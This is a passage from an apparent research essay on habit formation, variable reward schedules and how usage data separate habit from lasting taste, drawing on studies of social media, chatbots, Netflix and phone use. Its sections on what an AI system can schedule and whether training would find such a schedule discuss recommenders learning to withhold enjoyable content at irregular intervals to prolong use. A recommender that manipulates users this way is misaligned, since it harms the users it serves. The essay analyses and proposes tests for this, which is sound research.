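where α is a learning rate, as in the repetition rule for habits. Expected value moves by a fraction of the surprise, which is the reward minus the expectation. Cached values usually follow a rule of this kind, and the operant-conditioning rule of Curmei and colleagues also runs on surprise.

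Suppose a good video is worth 1 and a dull one 0. A user whose feed has always been good has a V near 1, and a user whose feed is good one time in four has a V near 0.25. Then both feeds turn permanently dull. With α at 0.1, each dull video removes a tenth of the remaining V. If people quit when V falls below 0.1, the first user quits after 22 dull videos and the second after 9. The rule therefore predicts that the user with the unreliable feed gives up sooner, which is the opposite of what the animals did.

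The rule still fails if we measure persistence relative to the starting point, because both users' expectations (V) halve about every 6.6 videos. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* makes the general point that models of this family have never explained long-standing results on how behaviour dies out. It proposes that animals detect a change in the rate of reward instead of lowering a stored value after each disappointment.

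### How many misses reveal a change

If every try used to be rewarded, a single miss shows that the schedule has changed. If one try in four was rewarded at random, a miss is the normal outcome, and the chance of n misses in a row under that schedule is 0.75ⁿ. This is 5.6 per cent for ten misses and 4.2 per cent for 11, so it takes 11 misses in a row for the chance to fall below 5 per cent. If one try in ten was rewarded, it takes 29.

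In both cases the user has missed nearly three rewards that the old schedule would have delivered on average (11 × 0.25 = 2.75 and 29 × 0.1 = 2.9). This fits an explanation in *Affective–associative two-process theory* that persistence depends on how many expected rewards fail to arrive.

The 5 per cent is the chance of such a run if nothing has changed. After seeing the run, a person may still be much more than 5 per cent sure that nothing has changed. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 1 per cent chance that the good videos have run out would need 27 misses in a row to become 95 per cent sure that they have.

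The same reasoning explains why unpredictability matters as well as scarcity. If every fourth try were rewarded, anyone keeping count would know by the fourth miss in a row that something had changed. On a variable schedule with the same average, it takes 11 misses in a row to raise the same suspicion, and no number of misses makes the change certain.

Several models build on this idea. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* describes a reinforcement learner that uses the time since its last reward to infer whether it is still in the rewarding situation, and that does show the persistence effect. *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* attributes the effect to shifts in the learner's beliefs about a hidden state of the world. The prediction-error rule may therefore suffice for learning within one situation, as long as a separate mechanism detects when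 the situation has changed.

Two older theories do not rely on such inferences. In frustration theory, animals that are rewarded only some of the time learn to keep responding while frustrated, because doing so has led to rewards before. In sequential theory, they learn that a run of unrewarded tries tends to end in a reward, so the run itself prompts another try. If the second theory is right, a string of dull videos could become a cue to keep scrolling, and part of the effect would be a cue-specific habit.

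Recent evidence is mixed on whether uncertainty itself makes animals more persistent. Animals rewarded on fewer tries usually get fewer rewards per minute too. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* separates the two in mice and finds that partial reward adds no persistence when rewards per minute are equal. Another team reached the opposite conclusion from a similar experiment, which compared a 12-second signal that led to food half the time with a 24-second signal that always did. But the two groups were responding at different rates before the food stopped, so their declines are hard to compare.

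If people also track rewards per minute, a feed of 30-second clips with one good clip in four might hold them no longer than a feed of reliably good two-minute clips, because both average one good clip every two minutes. Replacing three in four good clips with dull ones of the same length would lower that rate, so the usual persistence effect could still occur.

### An expectation variable beside habit

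Imagine two people who each open an app 20 times a day at the same cues. They have the same habit stock and, under the repetition rule, the same habit strength. One has always found something worth seeing, while the other has found something one time in four. If the app stops showing anything good, the first person has evidence of a change at the next visit, but the second may have to wait until the following day for similar evidence.

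A habit node can't tell these two people apart, but the expectation node from the previous section can. Write e for the expectation:

```
action(t), use x(t)                →  reward r(t)
reward r(t), expectation e(t)      →  expectation e(t+1)
expectation e(t), habit s(t)       →  use x(t)
```

The variable e has to include how often rewards come and how irregular they are, or at least a memory of recent runs. An average is not enough, because using one led the prediction-error rule to the wrong answer. The same is true under the older theories, which also depend on the pattern of past rewards.

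As with habit, the diagram allows a control incentive on expectation whenever the objective counts tomorrow's use. Companies have bad weeks, weak updates and a limited supply of excellent content, even if they rarely plan to stop rewarding users altogether. Users who are slow to conclude that a product has got worse will keep using it through more of these disappointing periods.

### Likes, posting and the slot-machine comparison

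People often compare social media to a slot machine. The comparison combines at least three claims: that people respond to online rewards, that unpredictable rewards keep them engaged more effectively than predictable ones, and that they persist after the rewards stop. The best data from real platforms concern only the first claim.

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They treated each post as a lever press and the likes it received as the reward, and asked whether likes affect how soon someone posts again. In their model, the surprise after a post is

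δ = R − C/τ − R̄τ,

where R is the number of likes, τ is the time since the previous post, C is the effort of posting and R̄ is the person's running estimate of their average net reward. Posting in quick succession costs effort, and waiting costs the likes one could have been collecting. If likes per post don't depend on the gap, the two costs balance at τ = √(C/R̄), so people should post sooner when likes have been plentiful.

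The gap between a user's posts on Instagram was about 18 per cent shorter, a reduction of roughly eight hours, when the user's estimated reward rate was high rather than low. On the forums, the gap was 8 per cent shorter for men's fashion, 16 per cent for women's fashion and 18 per cent for gardening. Under the square-root formula, a 1 per cent rise in the reward rate should shorten the gap by about 0.5 per cent. The observed reduction was 0.34 per cent on Instagram and between 0.18 and 0.41 per cent on the forums, so the effect was in the predicted direction but smaller. The learning model described about 70 per cent of the Instagram users better than a model in which likes had no effect.

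Because popular people may differ from others in other ways, Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment. For 25 minutes, 176 participants could post memes as often as they wanted. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. Participants waited 10.9 per cent longer between posts when they received fewer likes. This is reasonable evidence that likes cause people to post sooner, though the effect is modest.

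The experiment changed only the average number of likes between its two halves. The number was random in both, over a range of the same width, so the result is not evidence about unpredictability. Relative to the average, likes varied more in the low condition, where people posted more slowly. Likes also never stopped, so the experiment could not measure persistence.

*A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026), the main follow-up, supports the finding about reward but adds habit to it. The researchers developed their analysis on 1,138 Twitter users, preregistered it, and repeated it on another 1,558. In both groups, the best of seven models combined reward learning with a habitual component that repeats the person's recent posting pace regardless of likes. This hybrid also fitted better than the model of Lindström and colleagues.

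Turner and colleagues then checked whether reward learning was needed. Real users tended to post again sooner after a post that did better than their recent ones (standardised coefficient −0.031). Simulated users without reward learning showed no such pattern, and those simulated with the hybrid model showed a weaker one (−0.011). This suggests that the hybrid understates people's response to likes, even though it fits best overall.

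Frequent posters relied slightly more on the habitual component. There was no clear sign that they learned more slowly from likes in general, although a variant of the model suggested that they reacted less when a post did worse than expected. This would fit the idea that heavy users are slow to respond to disappointment, but Turner and colleagues did not vary the predictability of likes either. Neither study covers scrolling, which requires no photography or writing and may respond to rewards differently.

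*Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* describes research in which frequent gamblers took longer than recreational gamblers to stop responding after partial reinforcement, in which only some responses are rewarded. Long exposure to gambling might cause this difference, but people who are slow to stop might also be more likely to become frequent gamblers. The researchers called the evidence on partial reinforcement in gambling sparse.

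One large contest is evidence against the assumption that unpredictable rewards always have the strongest pull. In it, 3,521 people made 100 choices between two options, each with 25 one-cent rewards. Competing algorithms timed the rewards to steer people towards one option. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem designed the winner by hand around regularity, and describe it in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025). It gave rewards on the target option at slowly lengthening intervals that people could follow, and broke off the pattern when they tried the other option. People chose the target 69.8 per cent of the time, and those with the strongest preferences tended to earn less.

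The contest measured choices while rewards were still available, so its result is compatible with the animal results. Regular rewards might be better at drawing people in, and irregular ones at keeping them after rewards stop. The winning algorithm also held back the other option's rewards until people were unlikely to choose it, so regularity may not fully explain its success. Still, a company that randomised its rewards to imitate slot machines could end up with a less attractive product.

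### What an AI system can schedule

A recommender with ten good videos and thirty dull ones can order the feed so that the good ones come first, are evenly spaced or are scattered. Scattering them creates something close to a variable-ratio schedule, with a swipe as the action. The average quality of the forty videos is the same in any order, so a metric based on that average would not reveal the difference.

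Notifications work more like an interval schedule, because a friend's reply arrives after an unpredictable time however often the user checks. A system that announces each reply immediately makes checking unnecessary and the reward predictable. Holding replies back, or sending alerts that only sometimes lead to anything interesting, makes the reward uncertain again. The alert is also a cue, so its timing can affect both habit and expectation.

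Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so regenerating an answer produces a different one. Without randomness, users would get much the same answer and have little reason to try again. If a quarter of the answers satisfy a user, they will need four tries on average, and more than four nearly a third of the time. Developers control how much the answers vary and whether to offer one at a time or several together. But variety also helps someone who wants ideas for a story, and a person who gets a good answer can stop, so a regenerate button doesn't have to prolong use.

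M. Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon explicitly compared chatbot use with gambling in a 2025 analysis of eight chatbot interfaces, including ChatGPT, Claude, Character.AI and Replika. They identified four potentially addictive patterns: unpredictable answers, immediate and animated display of replies, notifications, and empathetic or agreeable responses (summarised in Iyer, 2025, *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction*). They linked unpredictable answers to research in which uncertain rewards increase the release of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation. Five of the eight chatbots displayed replies word by word, and two faded them in, which Shen and Yoon likened to the graphics on a slot machine.

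They analyzed interfaces, so their work identifies features that could increase chatbot use but doesn't measure whether they do. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later study of self-reports on Reddit, supports agreeable and instant replies as contributors to addiction. Its central explanation is that users can get exactly what they want with very little effort. That is closer to constant reward than to a slot machine, and the animal evidence suggests that such use would fade fairly quickly if the chatbot stopped giving users what they want. Unpredictable answers are therefore the least supported part of the case against chatbots for now.

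### Would training find such a schedule?

*Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022) gives a mathematical reason to think that maximising engagement could lead to rare, irregular rewards. It models a platform that supplies information to a user who wants to make a decision and can leave at any time. The platform has perfect information about the user's preferences and is designed to hold their attention for as long as possible.

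In the main example, the user chooses between two options that are equally likely to be right. A right choice adds 1 to the user's payoff, a wrong one subtracts 1, and each unit of time spent waiting subtracts 2. Useful items arrive at random. The user can absorb only so much information at once, so the platform can send useful items more often or make them more accurate, but not both.

The best feed for the user has useful items that are accurate 73 per cent of the time and take 0.11 units of time to arrive on average. After subtracting the loss from waiting, the user gains 0.24. The platform could instead make these items 92 per cent accurate but 3.6 times as slow to arrive. The user's gain would fall to 0.02, but they would still stay because that is better than leaving, and the platform would get 3.6 times as much attention. Making useful items rarer still would remove the remaining gain.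 In the general model, the platform's best strategy is a stream of mostly irrelevant items with a few highly informative ones at random moments, which leaves the user no better off than if they had never opened the app.

Random timing matters here because the user can't predict the remaining wait from how long they have already waited. If staying was worthwhile at the start, it is equally worthwhile after an hour of waiting. This mechanism differs from the one in the animal experiments because the user in this model knows the schedule, has no habits and would leave at once on learning that the rewards had stopped. Someone who had to infer the schedule from experience might be even easier to keep.

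No published work appears to show a trained system producing a variable-reward schedule unprompted. The nearest result is a simulation in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, which uses the same kind of task as the contest. An optimiser searched for the timing of rewards that would most strongly steer a simulated learner towards a target. The learner chose the target 64 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent under a simple hand-made schedule and 53 per cent when the optimiser relied on the wrong model of the learner. The researchers had asked for a schedule that steers choices, so this was not unprompted, but it suggests that a system would need a fairly accurate model of its users to gain much from timing.

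A recommender that tries to show only good videos but guesses right one time in four also puts its users on a variable-ratio schedule, so irregular rewards in a real feed would not show that training on long-term use caused them. A convincing test would compare two recommenders with the same videos and the same ability to predict what users like, one trained on the next click and the other on use over several weeks. If only the second learned to hold back, at irregular intervals, videos it predicted users would enjoy, the long-term objective would be the likely cause.

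## Telling habit apart from lasting taste in usage data

People who used an app yesterday are more likely than others to use it today. Habit would produce this pattern, but so would lasting differences in taste, because people who like the app use it on most days and others rarely open it. Economists call a causal effect of past use on present use state dependence, and they call lasting differences between people heterogeneity. Most of the update rules in the previous sections describe state dependence, but they don't help a researcher work out how much of the repetition in a usage log comes from habit.

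Whether repeated use comes from habit or lasting taste determines what a system can gain from an extra evening of use. The extra evening makes use the next evening more likely if the cause is habit, but has no after-effect if the cause is taste.

Economists had the same argument about unemployment, which *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) describes. One side held that being out of work makes a person more likely to be out of work again, so a policy that cuts unemployment briefly also lowers it in the long run. The other side held that some people are more prone to unemployment, so the benefit ends with the policy. Both views could explain why people who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again.

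Heckman illustrates the problem with urns. Each person repeatedly draws a ball from their own urn and puts it back, and a red ball means the event happens. Under heterogeneity, people have different mixes of balls, and the mixes never change. Under state dependence, everyone starts with the same mix, and drawing a red ball adds more red balls to that person's urn. Heckman also describes a drifting urn, in which some of the balls change at random after each draw, regardless of the colour drawn.

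### Two worlds with the same two-day record

Suppose an app's users open it on half of all days on average. In World 1, half of the users open it on 80 per cent of days and the other half on 20 per cent. Each person's days are independent of one another, so nobody has a habit. In World 2, all users are alike, and each opens the app with probability 0.68 after a day of use and 0.32 after a day without.

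The chance that a randomly chosen user opens the app on two consecutive days is

World 1: ½(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.34

World 2: 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34.

The chance of two days without use is also 0.34 in both worlds, and the chance of use followed by no use is 0.16, as is the chance of the reverse. A researcher with only two consecutive days of data on each user therefore cannot tell which world the users are in, however many users the data cover. In World 1, the repetition comes from lasting differences between users. Among people who opened the app yesterday, 80 per cent are heavy users, so the share who open it today is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

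The two worlds differ in other ways.

| | World 1 (taste) | World 2 (habit) |
|---|---|---|
| Use today after use yesterday | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Use on three days in a row | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Use, use, no use | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Use, no use, use | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Use today after use a week ago | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Use after an enforced day off | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Three days of use in a row are more common in World 1, where use reflects lasting taste, because the second day is further evidence that someone is a heavy user. In World 2, where use reflects habit, the chance of use depends only on the day before. Habit also makes days of use cluster together, while a lasting taste affects how many days a person uses the app but not how those days are arranged. Under lasting taste, two days of use and one without are therefore equally likely in any order.

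For the enforced day off, researchers choose users at random and block the app for a day. In World 1, these users' tastes are unchanged, and half of them open the app the next day. In World 2, everyone has just had a day without use, so only 32 per cent open it. The researchers have to impose the day off because people who skip a day by choice return at the same 32 per cent rate in both worlds. In World 1, this is because most of them are light users.

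The enforced day off also requires far fewer users. A researcher would need about 30 to separate the two predictions by two standard errors, while the comparison of three-day runs would require about 900.

### Long records and drifting tastes

The comparisons of ordinary records work only if tastes don't change. In a hypothetical World 3, each user opens the app exactly when in the mood for it. Whether the user is in the mood, which might depend on something like a quiet spell at work, stays the same the next day with probability 0.68, whether or not the user opens the app. World 3 is an extreme form of the drifting urn, and any sequence of days, however long, is exactly as likely in it as in World 2. But use has no effect on mood in World 3, so the probability of use the day after an enforced day off would be 0.50.

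A researcher with a long log can therefore rule out fixed tastes as the whole explanation, but can't separate habit from drifting tastes without an assumption about how tastes drift. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) makes a similar point about a general model of repeated choice. If the order of choices matters, a researcher can reject the model with stable types, but state dependence, changing types and other explanations remain possible.

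Heckman found such drift in the employment of married women. The unmeasured influences on whether a woman worked were less correlated the more years separated two observations. After allowing for this, he still found that past employment raised present employment among women past their childbearing years, though the effect was weak among younger women. Methods that accounted poorly for differences between women greatly overstated the effect of past employment.

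*Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (Dano, Honoré and Weidner, 2026) shows how large the error can be, using 47,933 soft-drink purchases by 8,100 US households in 2019. In 59 per cent of cases, a household bought the same category of drink as the time before. A standard model that accounted for price, income, household size and race attributed much of this repetition to habit. It estimated that buying cola last time multiplied the odds of buying it again, relative to a drink from another category, by about 4.6.

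Dano and colleagues then allowed each household to have its own lasting taste for every category. Estimating thousands of separate tastes from a few purchases each would distort the estimate of habit, so they cancelled the tastes out by comparing each purchase history with reshuffled versions of itself. The method requires at least three purchases after the first. The multiplier for cola fell from 4.6 to 1.15. Across the five categories, the habit coefficients fell from 1.5–2.5 to 0.02–0.29, while the estimated effect of price hardly changed.

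The fall might be smaller for apps. The soft-drink data cover which drink a household chooses when it buys one, often with no fixed cue and never with one like a phone beside the bed. But they are a good reason to doubt any measure of habit based only on repetition in a log. For example, the habitual component that Turner and colleagues found on Twitter repeats a person's recent posting pace. Someone with two free weeks would post quickly throughout them without any habit, so part of that component could reflect changes in free time.

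### The Digital Addiction experiment

In *Drivers of Digital Attention*, Aridor (2022) ran an experiment close to the enforced day off, shutting off Instagram or YouTube on participants' phones and monitoring how they spent their time. People who had lost Instagram used it less per day after they got it back, which neither World 1 nor World 3 predicts. A later version of the paper fits a model with inertia to this behaviour. However, people who lose an app for a while may also find other things to do, which would lower their use even if the old habit were intact.

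The estimates of ρ and λ given earlier come from a larger experiment that used financial incentives instead of a block. In spring 2020, Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and had them install tracking software. Every five seconds, the software recorded which app was open, but not what the app was showing. At the start, participants averaged 153 minutes a day on the six apps in the study.

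The researchers randomly offered a quarter of participants a bonus for using these apps less. It paid $50 for each hour someone cut from their average daily use over 20 days, or $2.50 per hour avoided, up to a total of $150. Participants learned about it three weeks before it started. In a separate random draw, the researchers gave 60 per cent of participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app, which they kept until the end of the study.

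On average, random assignment gives the bonus and comparison groups the same mix of tastes and the same drift in tastes. Once the payments end, both groups also face the same incentives, so any remaining difference must be an after-effect of the bonus.

| | Reduction in minutes per day | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| While the bonus was paid | 55.9 | 50.3 to 61.7 |
| First three weeks afterwards | 19.2 | 13.7 to 24.7 |
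| Next three weeks | 12.3 | 6.5 to 18.1 |

The bonus cut use by 39 per cent while it lasted, and about a third of that reduction remained in the first three weeks after the payments ended. This is strong evidence of state dependence.

The after-effect is weaker evidence of habit in the psychologist's sense. Allcott and colleagues point out that it could also come from learning and forgetting, from online friendships that lapse when neglected, or from cues. Someone who missed three weeks of a group chat might return to it less because the conversation has moved on. The habit stock covers all of these, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

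### Recovering ρ and λ by hand

The three reductions are enough to calculate both parameters of the habit-stock rule. While the bonus was in force, use was 55.9 minutes lower. This left the stock ρ × 55.9 lower in the following period, which reduced use by λ times as much:

λρ × 55.9 = 19.2, so λρ = 0.343.

One period later, two things hold use down. The 19.2 minutes of missing use have lowered the stock again, and part of the original shortfall is still there:

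λρ × 19.2 + λρ² × 55.9 = 12.3.

Since λρ × 55.9 is 19.2, the second term is just ρ × 19.2. Dividing through by 19.2 gives

λρ + ρ = 0.641.

Subtracting 0.343 leaves ρ = 0.298, so λ = 0.343 / 0.298 = 1.15. The published estimates are 0.299 and 1.15, and the difference in ρ is due to rounding.

These estimates depend heavily on the last measurement, which is the least precise. If the final reduction had been 9 minutes instead of 12.3, ρ would be 0.13 and λ would be 2.7. If it had been 16 minutes, ρ would be 0.49 and λ would be 0.70. Both reductions are well inside the confidence interval. The total effect of one extra minute of use is 1.96 minutes at the published estimates, but would be 1.6 minutes in the first case and 3.1 in the second. The experiment establishes that use persists, but leaves considerable uncertainty about how long the after-effects last and how large they are in total.

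### Temptation and foresight

The bonus can also be used to estimate temptation in dollars. A payment of $2.50 per hour reduced use by 55.9 minutes a day, or 22.36 minutes for each dollar per hour. The limit tool reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in its first three weeks. If the limits removed all temptation and did nothing else, temptation was worth 24.3 / 22.36 = $1.09 per hour. A charge of that size would then bring use down to what participants would have chosen in advance. Other methods in the paper give values between about $1 and $3.

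Over the full 12 weeks, the tool reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. Nobody paid participants to set limits, yet 78 per cent still had limits in the final weeks that were tight enough to affect their use. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. These choices are hard to explain if people were already using the apps exactly as much as they wanted. But participants spent about half the time saved by the limits on other phone apps, while the bonus caused no detectable shift to other apps.

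Temptation, amplified by habit, accounts for an average of 47.5 minutes of use a day, or the 31 per cent of use that Allcott and colleagues attribute to self-control problems. In a summary published in June 2026, they put the figure below 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and above 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

Participants did little to prepare for the bonus. With full foresight, they would have cut their use by 16.1 minutes a day before it began. In the second half of the waiting period they cut it by only 2.0 minutes a day, which is 12 per cent of that amount, the figure given earlier, and is not clearly different from zero. They cut back more in the first half, soon after hearing about the bonus. Planning would produce the opposite pattern, because cuts made shortly before the payments start do the most to lower the habit stock by then.

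Participants also predicted the after-effects quite accurately, so they seem to have known about their habits without taking them into account. Some economists test for habit by checking whether behaviour changes ahead of an announced price change. That test would have detected almost no habit here, despite the large after-effects.

Participants with neither the bonus nor the limits underestimated their use in the coming weeks by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. Allcott and colleagues infer that participants also underestimated temptation, by about a quarter.

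### How far the estimates reach

The participants selected themselves. About 3.3 million people saw the recruitment advertisements, 26,101 clicked on them and 1,933 ended up in the analysis. They were 34 years old on average, and two-thirds had a college degree, compared with under a third of American adults. Giving more weight to under-represented groups increases the estimated effect of temptation, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences. People who agree to let an app monitor their phone for three months may be unusually interested in changing how they use it.

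The experiment also began in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, and 88 per cent of participants said the pandemic had increased their phone use. Their answers about 2019 suggest they had similar self-control problems before the pandemic, though these answers relied on memory. Allcott and colleagues note that short videos have since become far more popular, and that the study included nobody under 18.

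The limit group's behaviour raises a more serious doubt about the model itself. The effect of the limits shrank over time, but the model implies that it should have grown. If this happened because limits don't weaken habits the way payments do, the 31 per cent estimate is too high. Without any build-up, self-control problems would account for 24.3 of the 153 minutes, or 16 per cent. Temptation plausibly explains at least a modest share of use in this group, and possibly a third.

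### Experiments that platforms already run

Researchers outside a company have to pay people or block their apps to run experiments, but platforms randomise routinely. To learn how people respond, many recommenders show some items they would not otherwise have chosen, which engineers call exploration.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) uses exploration at Netflix to estimate how much viewing the recommendations cause. The data cover about 2 million American users for 35 days in early 2025. In the model, a user chooses one of about 7,000 titles each day, or watches nothing. A title's appeal depends on how well it matches the user's current preferences, with a boost if Netflix recommends it. The model calculates current preferences from everything the user has watched so far.

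Netflix recommends titles that it expects people to like, so high viewing of recommended titles is weak evidence that the recommendations increased viewing. Zielnicki and colleagues therefore adjust for the information the recommender had about each user and title, and treat the remaining differences in what people were recommended as random. They estimate that engagement would fall by 12 per cent if Netflix recommended the most popular titles, and by 16 per cent if it recommended titles at random.

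The researchers checked the model against a separate five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix made some kinds of titles more prominent and others less prominent. The model's predictions of what viewers would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what they actually switched to.

The same random variation can reveal state dependence. Suppose exploration gives a random half of users a better selection tonight, which raises the share who watch something from 50 to 60 per cent. In World 1 and World 3, the two halves would watch equally often tomorrow if both then got the same recommendations. In World 2, the share watching tomorrow would be 10 × (0.68 − 0.32) = 3.6 percentage points higher in the half that had the better selection. A platform could make this comparison from its existing logs, without paying anyone or blocking anything.

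Zielnicki and colleagues do not report such a comparison. They say that exploration identifies state dependence in their model, but that they are more interested in how preferences evolve than in separating habit from taste. Their model does not represent lasting taste separately from viewing history. It assigns the same preferences to two people who have watched the same titles, even if one sought them out and the other watched them because of a chance recommendation. Researchers using a model like this could mistake taste for the effect of past viewing. The validation experiment doesn't resolve this, because it tested how viewers switch between titles, not whether watching today leads to more watching later.

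Even a clean comparison could reflect state dependence that has little to do with habit. For example, someone who starts a series tonight may return tomorrow to finish it. Researchers could exclude unfinished series, or wait several weeks before comparing the groups.

Another difficulty is that the recommender learns from past use. Watching a film tonight could improve tomorrow's recommendations and so increase use, even if the user hasn't changed. Dano and colleagues assume there is no such feedback, which is reasonable for supermarket prices but not for a personalised feed. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) studies what researchers can identify, and how many periods they need, when past choices do affect later conditions. It assumes that the feedback depends only on the recent past, whereas a feed may draw on years of clicks.

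People may also differ in how easily they form habits. If a company gives a redesigned app to a group that happens to include many people who form habits quickly, a simple comparison with other users would exaggerate the redesign's effect. *Event-Study Designs for Discrete Outcomes with Latent Transition Heterogeneity* (2026) handles cases like this by assuming a fixed number of hidden user types. Each type has its own probabilities of moving between states, such as from inactive to active, and its own chance of receiving the change. Researchers can then estimate the effect for each type separately. But they have to know the number of types beforehand, and the method assumes that, within a type, only a user's most recent state affects the next one, which would be false for cue-specific habits that survive a long break.

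### What usage data leave open

Some properties of habit would remain unknown even after a perfect experiment on use. One is the scale of the hidden stock. Suppose each minute of use adds c units to the stock, so that

s(t+1) = ρs(t) + c·x(t).

The data determine ρ and the product of λ and c, but not λ or c separately. Allcott and colleagues in effect set c equal to ρ and find that λ is 1.15. Setting c to 1 would instead give a λ of 0.34 and exactly the same predictions about use. A λ of 1.15 is therefore not large or small in itself, and comparing it with another paper's λ makes sense only if both use the same scale.

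The zero point is also a convention. In World 2, one could say that a day of use creates a pull towards the app, or that a day without it creates reluctance to return. Only the difference between 0.68 and 0.32 shows up in behaviour. Dano and colleagues have the same problem in their general model, where each previous choice can affect the appeal of every option. If they add a constant to every previous choice's effect on the appeal of one option, and subtract it from the person's taste for that option, the predicted choices don't change. They therefore have to fix such constants by choosing a reference point. Their soft-drink model avoids the problem by assuming that buying a category affects only that category's appeal.

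The most important unknown is φ (phi), the direct effect of habit on well-being in Allcott and colleagues' model. Habit, written s, makes each minute of use more enjoyable. It also adds φs to well-being, regardless of how much the person uses the apps in the current period. This direct effect could be positive if, for instance, past use has kept friendships alive, or negative if past use has left someone restless and unable to concentrate.

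Because s depends only on past use, nothing a person does today can change today's φs. A person who thinks only about the present therefore makes the same choice whatever φ is. Two such people could each spend 153 minutes a day on the apps and respond identically to the bonus, the limits and a better recommender, even if habit makes each day a little better for one and a little worse for the other.

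Someone who planned ahead would take φ into account, because using the apps today increases tomorrow's stock. They would use the apps less if φ were negative, but also if they liked the apps less. Allcott and colleagues can't separate these two explanations in the version of their model that allows some foresight, though their participants barely planned ahead anyway.

The estimate of temptation indicates that people use the apps more than they would have chosen beforehand. It doesn't fill this gap, because φ concerns what a habit does to people once they have it. Session lengths don't help either. In the model from *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, longer sessions mean happier users if people never act on impulse. If people do act on impulse, a long session can come from enjoyment or from a series of impulses that the person's long-run self would have resisted.

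A company that wants to know what it could gain from habit needs only ρ, λc and its planning horizon. From these it can calculate, without knowing φ, that one extra minute of use today leads to nearly another minute later. Finding out whether the habit is good or bad for the user requires measuring something other than use.

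## Measuring habit and compulsion in individual users

The bonus experiment estimates how much habit adds to use on average. A company or researcher may instead want to know whether a particular user has a habit, or is trying to stop and failing. Several existing instruments cover different parts of the diagram.

| Instrument | What it records | What it misses | Where it fits in the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
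| Devaluation test | Whether someone keeps acting once the outcome is worthless | Whether the cause is strong habit or weak planning | Habit |
| Automaticity questionnaire | How automatic an action feels | Actions people don't notice or remember | Habit |
| Addiction scale | Preoccupation, failed attempts to stop, harm | Which cues trigger use | Satisfaction of stated preferences, and wanting |
| Usage log | When and where someone acts | Reasons and resolutions | Use and cue |
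| Fitted model | How past use relates to present use | Changes in taste that look like habit | Habit, if the model is right |

### When the outcome loses its value

In a devaluation test, like those on overtrained rats, behaviour that continues after its outcome has lost its value is the sign of a habit. In human versions, experimenters let participants eat their fill of a snack, disconnect an electrode that used to deliver shocks, or tell participants that a token no longer earns points.

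For years, only one experiment, a 2009 study with 31 participants, had found that longer training makes people more likely to keep repeating an action after it stops being useful. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce the same effect. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The researchers then unplugged the electrode on one wrist, and the students who had practised more were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist.

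The last attempt followed the 2009 procedure closely. Fifty-one people pressed keys to earn M&Ms and popcorn for either one or three days, then ate as much as they wanted of one of the two snacks. The three-day group pressed an average of about 11,400 times and the one-day group about 2,100 times, but both groups cut back equally on pressing for the snack they had just eaten their fill of. In a final round, participants had only 0.8 seconds to respond, which should favour habit, but they pressed for the unwanted snack an average of only 2.6 times out of 27.

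Persistence would also be hard to interpret if it appeared. It could come from a strong habit or from a failure to think about consequences, and de Wit and colleagues suspect that this failure explains much of the persistence in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. For example, someone who keeps opening a worthless feed at midnight may be too tired to plan rather than acting from a strong habit.

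Other laboratory tests haven't solved the problem. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) examines a test in which responding starts to prevent the reward. Nebe and colleagues gave 220 people six habit tasks. They found no evidence that the approaches measure the same thing, and no association between task results and the habits people reported in daily life.

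*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (Gera, Barak and Schonberg, 2023) reports more success outside the laboratory. The 133 participants could open a game on their own phones at any time to dig for gold, which was worth real money. Each visit took about ten seconds and cost a little gold. After three or ten days, the game announced that the player's warehouse was full until the next day, so further visits could earn nothing. According to the fitted model, players with three days of training kept visiting at 12 per cent of their usual rate, compared with 23 and 28 per cent in the two groups with longer training.

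This is reasonable evidence that longer training makes people persist, but the experiment did not produce a good measure for individuals. The researchers' planned index, on which 1 means that a player stopped completely and 0 means no change, averaged 0.47 after short training and 0.45 after long training, which is no real difference. Heavier players also stopped more readily than lighter ones, so treating heavy use as a sign of strong habit would be a mistake.

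The test may work better on habits that people already have. The supplement to *Context-sensitivity of behavior in field data* (Buyalskaya, Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale. They ate less of the stale popcorn in a meeting room, or when they had to use their non-dominant hand.

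A platform could run a similar test by showing a user, for one day, only videos they had already seen, and counting how often they opened the app at their usual times. It would have to tell the user beforehand. Otherwise, a user used to dull stretches might keep checking because they reasonably expected something good to turn up.

### Questionnaires about habit and addiction

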